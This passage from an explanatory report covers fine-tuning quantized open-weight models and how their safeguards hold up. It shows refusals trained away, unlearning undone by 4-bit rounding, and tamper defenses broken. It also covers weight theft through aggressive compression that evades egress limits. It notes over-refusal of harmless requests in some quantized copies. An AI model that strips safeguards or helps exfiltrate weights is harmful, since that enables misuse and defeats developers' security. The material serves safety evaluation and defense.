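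In February 2026 Unsloth added faster training for mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-R1, on data-center GPUs and on older gaming cards such as the RTX 3090. R1 is far too large for a gaming card, even at four bits. AMD (2026) announced in July that Unsloth officially supports AMD GPUs, from the MI300 series to Radeon gaming cards.

Standard tools also lack full support for quantizing mixture-of-experts models, though this obstacle is temporary, like a missing kernel. Most of these models' weights are in the experts, groups of weights of which the model uses only a few for each token. Recent versions of Hugging Face's main software library store all of a layer's experts as one block of numbers, and common quantization programs skip such blocks without warning. A page on Hugging Face reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, loaded "in 4-bit", took 55.6 GB instead of about 15 GB. The "quantized"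 version of a larger model, with 95% of its weights in the experts, still took 1.4 TB. The page also cites Unsloth's advice against using 4-bit QLoRA on mixture-of-experts models for this reason, though Unsloth's own program handles gpt-oss.

Training can also fail on one chip and work on another. On GPUs that compute in FP16, such as NVIDIA's older T4, the training error of gpt-oss went to infinity until Unsloth fixed its software. The likely cause is the narrow range of numbers that FP16 can represent.

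### Sending the adapter alone

Someone who has trained an adapter can send only the adapter to another machine, merge it into the weights and quantize them again, or convert the whole model to 16 bits. Sending only the adapter transfers the least data. At two bytes per weight, its 207 million weights take up about 0.4 GB, a hundredth the size of the 4-bit base, and anyone who already has the base can use it.

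An adapter trained on a quantized model is fitted to that version of the model. Quantization turns the weights W into Ŵ = W + E, where E is the rounding error, and training on Ŵ partly corrects for E. The 16-bit original has no such error, and a copy in another format has a different one. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) compares one adapter shared by several versions of a model, at 2.5 to 4 bits per weight, with an adapter trained for each version. The shared adapter was much less accurate. The model was RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, and the only task was judging whether film reviews were positive, so the drop in accuracy could be quite different for a modern model.

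LoftQ, a successor to QLoRA, chooses the quantized weights and the starting values of A and B together before fine-tuning begins, so that Ŵ + BA is as close as possible to W. The adapter therefore offsets part of E from the start. This gives training a better starting point, but it also ties the adapter more closely to one set of quantized weights.

The receiving machine's software can also introduce errors. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan found in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) that their serving program rounded the base model's output to BF16 before adding the adapter's much smaller contribution and rounding again. In tests on a small model, the adapter acted at only 40 to 50% of its strength. With a model of 120 billion weights, the program did not apply the adapters on 80 of 232 matrices and gave no error message. A separate adapter also takes time to compute. In one test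 by Li, Wang and colleagues in *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), it made prefill 5.6% slower and decoding 24% slower.

### Merging and requantizing

Merging adds the adapter to the base and rounds the sum:

new weights = Q(Ŵ + s × BA)

Adding the adapter to the quantized weights Ŵ and rounding the result produces one ordinary file that any program for the format can run at full speed. But the rounding can erase the fine-tuning, for the same reason that training cannot change the codes directly. Every weight in Ŵ already equals an allowed value, so if the adapter moves a weight by less than half a step, rounding moves it back.

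Li and colleagues measured the effect on four models that had public 4-bit versions. In one of their tests, Banking77, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The table gives the percentage it sorted correctly:

| Model | Format | Before fine-tuning | With a separate adapter | After merging and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NVFP4 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | NVFP4 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
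| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MXFP4 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

The merge erased about 85% of Llama's improvement and all of Qwen's. Better rounding does not necessarily help. In 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks that Li and colleagues examined, the closest 4-bit approximation to the modified weights was the unmodified block, so a method that minimizes the error in the weights tends to restore the old model. GPTQ, which minimizes the error in each layer's output, did much better. In one run with Llama, it kept an accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 55.1% for AWQ. When rounding removes part of an update, GPTQ passes that part on to the next weights, so small updates can probably add up until they change a weight's 4-bit code.

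The small losses of the two MXFP4 models are surprising, since MXFP4 is the coarser format. In a minority of their blocks, the update led the software to choose a different scale, which may have let some of the change through. But the two formats were also tested on different models, and Li and colleagues caution against crediting the format. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), written by an NVIDIA team, in fact reports a large loss in MXFP4. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to reason in languages other than English and to stop refusing harmless requests, with these success rates:

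| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in MXFP4 | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned in BF16 | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned in BF16, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned with quantization-aware training, in MXFP4 | 100% | 97% |

Merging a very small update into a model can erase much of it, even at 16 bits. Sandha and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, which has 120 billion weights, to make fewer mistakes in long programming tasks. They kept the update small to protect the model's other abilities, and the typical weight moved by only 1.5% of the gap between neighboring 16-bit (BF16) values. Merging the adapter into the BF16 model removed 66% of the update, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. Merging it into NVIDIA's own low-precision version, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, removed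 93% and changed none of the 4-bit codes. A file merged this way still loads and runs normally, so the loss shows up only in tests or in a comparison of the weights.

### Adapters that survive rounding

The remedy is to apply quantization-aware training to the adapter. The program predicts each token with the merged and rounded weights, so training improves the model that users will run. Sandha and colleagues compared such an adapter with an ordinary one trained on the same examples. After merging into BF16, both had lost about two-thirds of their updates. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, the ordinary adapter scored 63.5 and the quantization-aware one 69.1. The unmodified model scored 63.3 in the same set-up, though NVIDIA reports 60.7. The adapter's success therefore depends on whether the surviving updates have the intended effect, as well as on how much of the update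 survives.

Li and colleagues found that adapters trained this way lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when merged, in all four of their models. But the program that merges the adapter has to round exactly as the training program did. Other common ways of rounding to the nearest value lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Always rounding toward zero reduced accuracy to almost nothing, although Li and colleagues found no serving software that does this.

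Several methods avoid new rounding by changing only the numbers that a block's weights share. QA-LoRA restricts the adapter so that it shifts all the weights in a block by the same amount, which the merge can add to the block's offset. MXFP4 and NVFP4 have no offsets, so Scale-QLoRA, a method by Li and colleagues, adjusts the scales instead. For an NVFP4 block with the codes 1, −4, 3 and 6, raising the scale from 0.1 to 0.11 changes the weights from 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.11, −0.44, 0.33 and 0.66. Scale-QLoRA restricts the scales to allowed values during training, so merging introduces no error. Adjusting only the scales allows much less freedom than changing each weight, yet Scale-QLoRA reached 93.7% on Banking77 with Llama, compared with 93.0% for the adapter trained with rounding.

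The results were less stable for writing database queries. Two Scale-QLoRA runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by nearly twenty points, mostly because of syntax errors in the queries. The method also affects how modified copies can be recognized, because it changes the hash of the whole file but leaves the codes, which make up about 90% of the file, identical to the original's.

For NVIDIA's low-precision Nemotron, Sandha and colleagues found that training the matrices stored in 4 bits would not change their codes unless the corrections were about a hundred times as large. They therefore trained adapters only on matrices that NVIDIA stores in 8 or 16 bits. The resulting model beat the original on all five programming tests, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The BF16 version had gained 1.2 to 8.4 points, but the difference comes mainly from Terminal-Bench, and the low-precision version gained more on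 two of the other tests. Fine-tuning can therefore change the behavior of a model stored mostly in 4 bits by adjusting only the weights kept at higher precision.

### Converting back to 16 bits

The remaining option is to dequantize the model and treat it as an ordinary 16-bit one. For MXFP4, this step adds no error, because BF16 can exactly represent each 4-bit value multiplied by its power-of-two scale. Dequantizing does not undo the original rounding, and the weights take up nearly four times as much memory. But every existing training method then works, including full training, and the resulting model runs on hardware and software that cannot read the 4-bit format.

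OpenAI describes this route in a guide to fine-tuning gpt-oss. According to the guide, public software cannot train directly in MXFP4, so users should train in BF16 or with QLoRA. They can then merge the adapter in BF16 and, if they want a small file, convert the result back to MXFP4, or they can keep the adapter separate. Models fine-tuned with Unsloth's version of QLoRA at first ran only in Unsloth. Unsloth now dequantizes gpt-oss during the merge and exports a BF16 model for llama.cpp and other programs.

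*Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) describes compressing gpt-oss-120b to 60 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b to 9 billion, training the smaller models in BF16 to imitate the originals, and converting them back to MXFP4 with further training. This took eight servers with H200 GPUs. In a smaller project, *gpt-oss-20b-commit (MLX, MXFP4)*, the Hugging Face user dzdave describes merging an adapter for summarizing code changes into gpt-oss-20b and publishing the result in MXFP4 for Apple's computers.

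### Modifying a model without its 16-bit original

Publishing only a 4-bit version of a model does not prevent others from modifying it, and a thief who obtains only that version can modify it too. People modified a quantized Mistral model that leaked in 2024. The same training methods can add a language or remove a refusal. Rounding the weights again after merging in an adapter makes a modified model harder to distribute as a small file, but only for someone who merges carelessly. Sending the adapter separately or keeping the merged model at 16 bits avoids the second rounding.

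Memory still limits who can fine-tune quantized models, but QLoRA needs little more of it than inference does. At 4.25 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 62 GB, and Unsloth puts the memory needed to fine-tune it at 65 GB. A trillion-weight model at 4.5 bits leaves about 77 GB free on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which is enough for adapters and short training texts if the software can handle the model's experts. Full 16-bit training required several times as much hardware as running the model, but with QLoRA, most people who can run a model with some memory to spare can also change it.

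## Experiments on safeguards after quantization and fine-tuning

A developer that publishes weights needs to know which of its safeguards will still work after quantization and further training. Safeguards that run on a host's machines, such as filters, account checks and usage logs, do not come with the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such additions as trivial to disable but still recommends them as protection against accidents and unskilled misuse.

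Safeguards built into a model's weights are copied along with them. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it, either by filtering the training data or by removing the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Quantization then changes nearly every weight slightly, and fine-tuning can change them in any direction the user chooses.

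### Refusals after quantization

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with quantized copies. At eight bits, small rounding differences changed the text, and between 3% and 10% of the answers changed from compliance to refusal or the reverse. Changes in the two directions roughly canceled out, so overall refusal rates did not change significantly.

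At four bits, two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) before quantization and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests phrased in the same style, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen2.5-3B became easier to misuse. When an answer had already begun to comply, the 4-bit copy went on to harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. A language model scored these answers. Kaya also read a sample and estimated the increase at 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 points. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

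An average over several models can hide such changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused on average 18.6% of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, with models of up to 7 billion weights. The last column of the table counts versions whose text quality stayed within two points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points:

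| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Good quality, far fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |

(The last two columns use different measures of refusal, so a Q3_K_S version can appear in the last one.) In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of a Llama model with a billion weights refused 68 points less often, while its quality score rose by more than eight points. Someone who relied on the quality score would have approved the copy. That score mainly compares answers with reference texts, and it is probably crude, since rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much.

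Q4_K_M did well in these tests, and Kaya found no significant shift with it in the two models that other 4-bit formats had changed. The two studies got different results for AWQ. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 percentage points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. The studies used different prompts, and their AWQ copies may also have differed, since AWQ's result depends on the software and the calibration data.

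Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the best method for one model can be the worst for another. They asked 1,067 difficult questions and counted the percentage of safe answers:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
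| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists who rated some of the Llama answers judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the QUIK copy and 13.5% for the 2-bit QUIP# copy. The 2-bit copy also produced gibberish or repetition in 6.3% of its answers, so a general decline in quality explains part of the increase in unsafe answers.

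*Q-resafe* (2025) finds that every quantization method it tested reduced safety, and proposes a repair step after quantization. The null results for Q4_K_M and QUIK contradict this as a general rule. Users can also quantize the key-value cache, which reduces safety mostly at very low precision. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma-2-9B refused 73% of harmful requests with a 16-bit or 4-bit cache and 13% with a 2-bit one.

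### Why the direction varies

Quantization's effect on refusals depends on the particular rounding errors that a method makes in a particular model, which would explain why studies of different quantized copies disagree. To test whether any disturbance of the weights would weaken refusals, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors of the 4-bit copies within each block or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Six such disturbances changed compliance by an average of 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B, neither distinguishable from zero. Reversing the sign of every real error moved compliance in both models in the opposite direction from quantization, and doubling the errors enlarged the original effect.

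Even with the errors halved, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, while its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed. A standard quality check of the quantized file would probably have missed the shift in compliance. Measurements inside the model did not reliably predict such shifts either. Kaya covered only three small models, but Kadadekar's attempts to spot dangerous copies from their internal states also mostly failed.

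Researchers have also shown that a model can seem sound at full precision and misbehave once quantized. Whoever deploys a quantized copy therefore has to test it, even if the developer tested the original thoroughly. Kaya recommends giving both versions the same prompts and using an 8-bit copy to gauge how much answers vary by chance. Kadadekar offers a less demanding first screen, based on changes in the stock phrases that open a refusal. The screen flagged all ten of the most worrying copies and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized ones, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same data.

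### Forgotten material that comes back

Quantization has a more predictable effect on unlearning, which developers use to make a trained model forget private, copyrighted or dangerous material without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other knowledge. On average, the models retained 21% of the material they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as plain rounding.

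The cause is the same rounding that can erase a merged adapter. Unlearning changes the weights very little, to avoid damaging everything else the model knows. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.30 in a block whose largest weight is 0.70. With a 4-bit scale of 0.1, both values get the code 3. With an 8-bit scale of about 0.0055, the codes are 58 and 54, so the change survives. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the general case, in which two nearby weights are likely to share a code if the change is less than half a step. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the chance that a small change alters the code is

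chance ≈ size of change / step

Steps in 4-bit quantization are about 16 times as large as in 8-bit, so a change to the weights that alters 16% of the 8-bit codes would alter only about 1% of the 4-bit codes. The 4-bit model therefore ends up almost the same as it would have been without unlearning.

One test shows this closely. The model is a Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had learned a set of BBC news articles. The scores measure how far its output matches the articles or the correct answers, so low scores in the first two columns mean that it has forgotten:

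| Version | Repeating removed articles | Questions on removed articles | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| After unlearning | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| After unlearning, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Trained without the removed articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Trained without the removed articles, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

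After quantization, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the quantized original in all three columns. Its scores on the retained articles, which unlearning had lowered, also recover. A model trained without the removed articles has no knowledge of them to recover, and quantization changes its scores on them only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive quantization by changing the weights more, but only in the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Their method, SURE, reduced the 4-bit model's scores on the removed articles to 19.3 and 34.6, but also reduced its score on the retained articles to 32.5. In one test on the Harry Potter books, SURE cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision.

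In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a second explanation for the failure. Unlearning tends to find a solution that works only within a narrow range of weights, so a small change to the weights can undo the forgetting. They therefore round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, which steers training toward a more stable solution, and change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With the same news articles as before, the 4-bit model scored 22.2 and 33.0 on the removed articles, about the same as a model that had never seen them. It scored 38.9 on the retained articles, better than with SURE but below the 46.5 of the 4-bit model trained without the removed articles. Unlearning can therefore survive quantization, though the model loses some of its other knowledge. These tests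 do not show whether unlearning also survives fine-tuning meant to recover the removed knowledge.

### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

Further training quickly removes most of a model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights. The training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's score on graduate-level science questions. Outsiders soon did the same, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards have appeared since the release.

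Several research groups have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. One method, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe afterwards. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both methods and found them vulnerable to simple attacks.

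Developers of defenses against tampering often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to *TamperBench* (2026), independent testers have found that the best of them last only several hundred. The results differ partly because each group chooses its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* applied a common test to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. The UK AI Security Institute says a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

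Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

### Filtering the training data

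O'Brien and colleagues had more success leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. A first filter searched for suspicious terms and let more than 90% of the documents through. In one version, a small language model then examined the remaining documents to avoid discarding harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

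The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but no better than chance on the strictest test of threat-related biology. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much training as defenses added after a model was trained had withstood.

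Each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect finding good training data to be the greater obstacle. The public biology dataset they used contains only relatively harmless material, and the collection of datasets and tests it belongs to cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting more dangerous text would take expert knowledge, which QLoRA and cheaper hardware do not provide.

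However, the filtered models could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers put one in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behavior does not depend on precise facts that a model can learn only from a small share of its training data.

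The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were small and not very capable, and multiple-choice questions measure only part of what an attacker would need. It is uncertain whether filtering works as well on a much larger model. OpenAI halved several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's training data and saw no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction. But the remaining half may have been enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of the text. Other differences between the two OpenAI models could also have masked an effect.

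### Planning for safeguards to fail

OpenAI did not rely on gpt-oss's safeguards when it decided to publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

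The resulting model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that the modified model did not reach the High level.

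Wallace and colleagues also concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open models already available. They did not give those other models the same extra training, so the true difference may be smaller. But comparing a model with existing ones becomes less reassuring with each stronger release, because every new model raises the baseline for the next. Özcan and colleagues call this baseline a moving target and object that OpenAI made the judgment under its own rules, without external oversight. A test of gpt-oss in 2025 also cannot show that a more capable open model would be equally safe after the same training.

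Özcan and colleagues nevertheless think it is far too early to dismiss safeguards in the weights. Refusals add little work for people who want to misuse a model, because once one person publishes a copy without them, everyone else can use it. Missing knowledge is more likely to delay misuse, because the first person to restore it needs good data as well as a GPU. That could give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly, as Özcan and colleagues recommend. But the delay ends for everyone once someone publishes a restored model. None of the safeguards in these experiments has been shown to hold against a determined person who has the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute says that no current method offers a hard guarantee. For the most dangerous models, it lists keeping the weights closed as a strong defense.

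## Analyses of weight theft: file size, outflow limits and hardware protection

Quantization makes a closed model's weights quicker to steal because there is less to copy. Public evidence on how much this helps a thief comes from calculations, experiments with small models, and developers' descriptions of their own security, which omit details that attackers could use.

### Transfer time

Size alone offers little protection. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 2 TB of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits take about four and a half hours. Size becomes a defense when the operator sets an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the servers:

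minimum transfer time = compressed size / permitted outflow

An outflow limit works no matter how the attacker got in. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have taken more than 10 GB over the network. The model's answers to customers also count toward the limit, so a real theft would take longer than the minimum time.

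More time also gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft every day. The chance that a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed is then (1 − p)^T. For a trillion weights and a limit of 10 GB a day, this gives:

| Bits per weight | File size | Minimum time | Unnoticed if p = 0.1% | Unnoticed if p = 1% | Unnoticed if p = 5% |
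|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 200 days | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 4.5 | 563 GB | 56 days | 95% | 57% | 6% |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14 days | 99% | 87% | 48% |

Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, the thief would probably succeed even with the 16-bit file, so compression saves time but hardly changes the outcome. Compression matters far more if the daily chance is 5%. The thief then has almost no chance of stealing the 16-bit file, but an almost even chance of stealing the smallest one.

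The model leaves out the possibility that more activity by the attacker may raise the chance of detection, and that the operator might notice the computing power used to compress the weights on the compromised servers. It also leaves out people who can enter the building. An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB.

### How small a stolen file can be

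A stolen file can be smaller than one for everyday use because it doesn't have to be quick to unpack, or run at all, as long as the thief can repair the model afterwards with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller it can be. They replaced groups of weights with the closest entries in a list of typical patterns, rebuilt approximate weights from the list, and trained the damaged model on ordinary text and instructions. This training can change the weights freely because the repaired model doesn't have to fit the compressed format again.

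They measured abilities on two models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. The table gives their scores on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25%, and their prediction error on web text:

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4 | 4.27 |
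| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 | 3.22 |

At 1.15 bits, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, which is the most striking result. The compression is 13.9-fold (16 / 1.15), though Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold and say there was no loss of performance. But the model got worse at predicting text. Its prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

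The knowledge came from the stolen weights. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored no better than guessing. The training used a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the seven trillion Alibaba used to train the original.

The larger model fared much worse. At 1.52 bits, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5, and it lost about half of its lead over guessing. A thief would have done better to steal the smaller model, which scored 55.5 at 2.03 bits and takes up less than a third of the space. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the larger model scored about the same as with AQLM, an existing quantization method for everyday use. But the larger model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so a thief who trained it for longer could probably recover more.

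A model can also lose some capability and still score well on MMLU. A frontier model is worth stealing mainly for its performance on long, difficult tasks, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

Repairing the model also takes far more hardware than running it in quantized form. At 16 bytes per weight, full training of a trillion-weight model would need 16 TB of memory, or 200 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting intermediate results. At $3 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $600 an hour, which most individuals could not afford but a company or a government could. The repaired model could then be quantized to 4.5 bits per weight in the usual way and run on a single eight-GPU server.

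### The 160-fold estimate

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction that would make the file smaller than 1 GB. They base this on the average squared error between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low all the way down to 0.1 bits, but they did not test what the model could still do at that size.

The estimate of 0.1 bits per weight is hard to reconcile with the rate-distortion bound. For independent, normally distributed weights, the mean squared error at that size is at least 87% of the variance. Storing nothing and setting every weight to the average would give an error of 100%. Reducing the error to 1% takes at least 3.3 bits per weight, 33 times the estimate.

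The most likely explanation is the scale of the weights. A squared error can only be judged relative to the variance of the weights, and Brown and colleagues do not mention dividing by it. If the weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, their variance would be 0.0004, and setting them all to zero would produce an error of only 0.0004. That would look tiny on a graph, even though the model would no longer work. Large networks also tend to have smaller weights, because each output adds up more products. The error would therefore seem to fall as models grow, even if they were no easier to compress. Brown and colleagues report this trend and call it surprising.

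The weights of large models may also contain strong patterns, which would make the bound irrelevant, but one of the paper's experiments offers little support for this. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to have less correlation between the rows of its matrices, it became only 3 to 10% harder to compress, so those correlations had probably not helped compression much.

The measurements of text prediction are also inconclusive. According to the main text, quality drops off at around 0.1 bits per weight for the smallest model tested, which has 70 million weights, but the appendix puts that point at 0.5 to 0.6 bits. The 14-fold reduction was therefore measured for one small model on one test, and the 160-fold reduction is a conjecture. If a 160-fold reduction were possible, a trillion weights would fit into 12.5 GB, and a thief could copy them out in 30 hours under a limit of 10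 GB a day.

### Serving customers under an egress limit

A lower limit would offset better compression, but customers still have to receive their answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data an average user might receive each day, and these estimates show how many users a limit of 10 GB a day could serve:

| Daily output per user | Data per user | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 333,000 |
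| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 6,500 |
| The same, plus half an hour of speech | 30 MB | 330 |
| The same, plus half an hour of video | 1.2 GB | 8 |

A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 TB of text a day, more than the entire 16-bit file of a trillion-weight model. The service would therefore need a separate outflow limit for each group of servers, and the protection would depend on attackers not controlling many groups at once. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech, so that a strict limit only has to allow for text.

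Rinberg and colleagues, a team from Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic, propose to tighten the limit further by compressing the text. A small model runs on both sides of the limit, and the sender transmits only what it fails to predict. With arithmetic coding, the standard technique, a token to which the small model gives the probability p takes up

bits = −log₂(p)

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits. Without compression, every token takes about 17 bits.

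Compression with the open-weight model Mistral 7B reduced chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Adding adapters trained on particular topics reduced them to 9%, or 10% if software had to pick the adapter from the user's prompt. Ordinary compression programs reduced similar conversations to 36 to 49%, so the adapter method compresses roughly four times as well. An operator using it could cut the daily outflow limit from 10 GB to 2.5 GB without refusing any users, and stealing the 4.5-bit file would then take 225 days instead of 56. That roughly offsets the time a thief would save by compressing the weights from 4.5 bits to 1.15.

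The scheme requires both sides to compute exactly the same probabilities, which rounding differences between GPUs can prevent. A single mismatch can garble the rest of the message. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using identical hardware, software and batch sizes on both sides, which gives up hardware portability, or adding a few bits to correct small differences, which gives up some of the compression.

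The paper's title refers to a more radical method, in which a small model drafts an answer and sends a large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected servers. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Opus 4.5 this way, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had failed on its own, depending on the test.

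Most of this improvement had little to do with Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved between 6.5% and 67%. Using Opus's answers instead changed the results on individual tests by between minus 4 and plus 9 percentage points. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which would not be the case in real use. The tests covered only mathematics, science and programming. Text compression could soon allow tighter egress limits if both sides can be kept synchronized, but ten-bit answers are still far from replacing a chatbot's output.

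### What Anthropic says it has deployed

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research institute RAND, proposes five security levels based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out. These are amateurs at level 1, professional hackers at level 2, criminal groups and insiders at level 3, the routine operations of the most capable states at level 4, and those states' top-priority operations at level 5.

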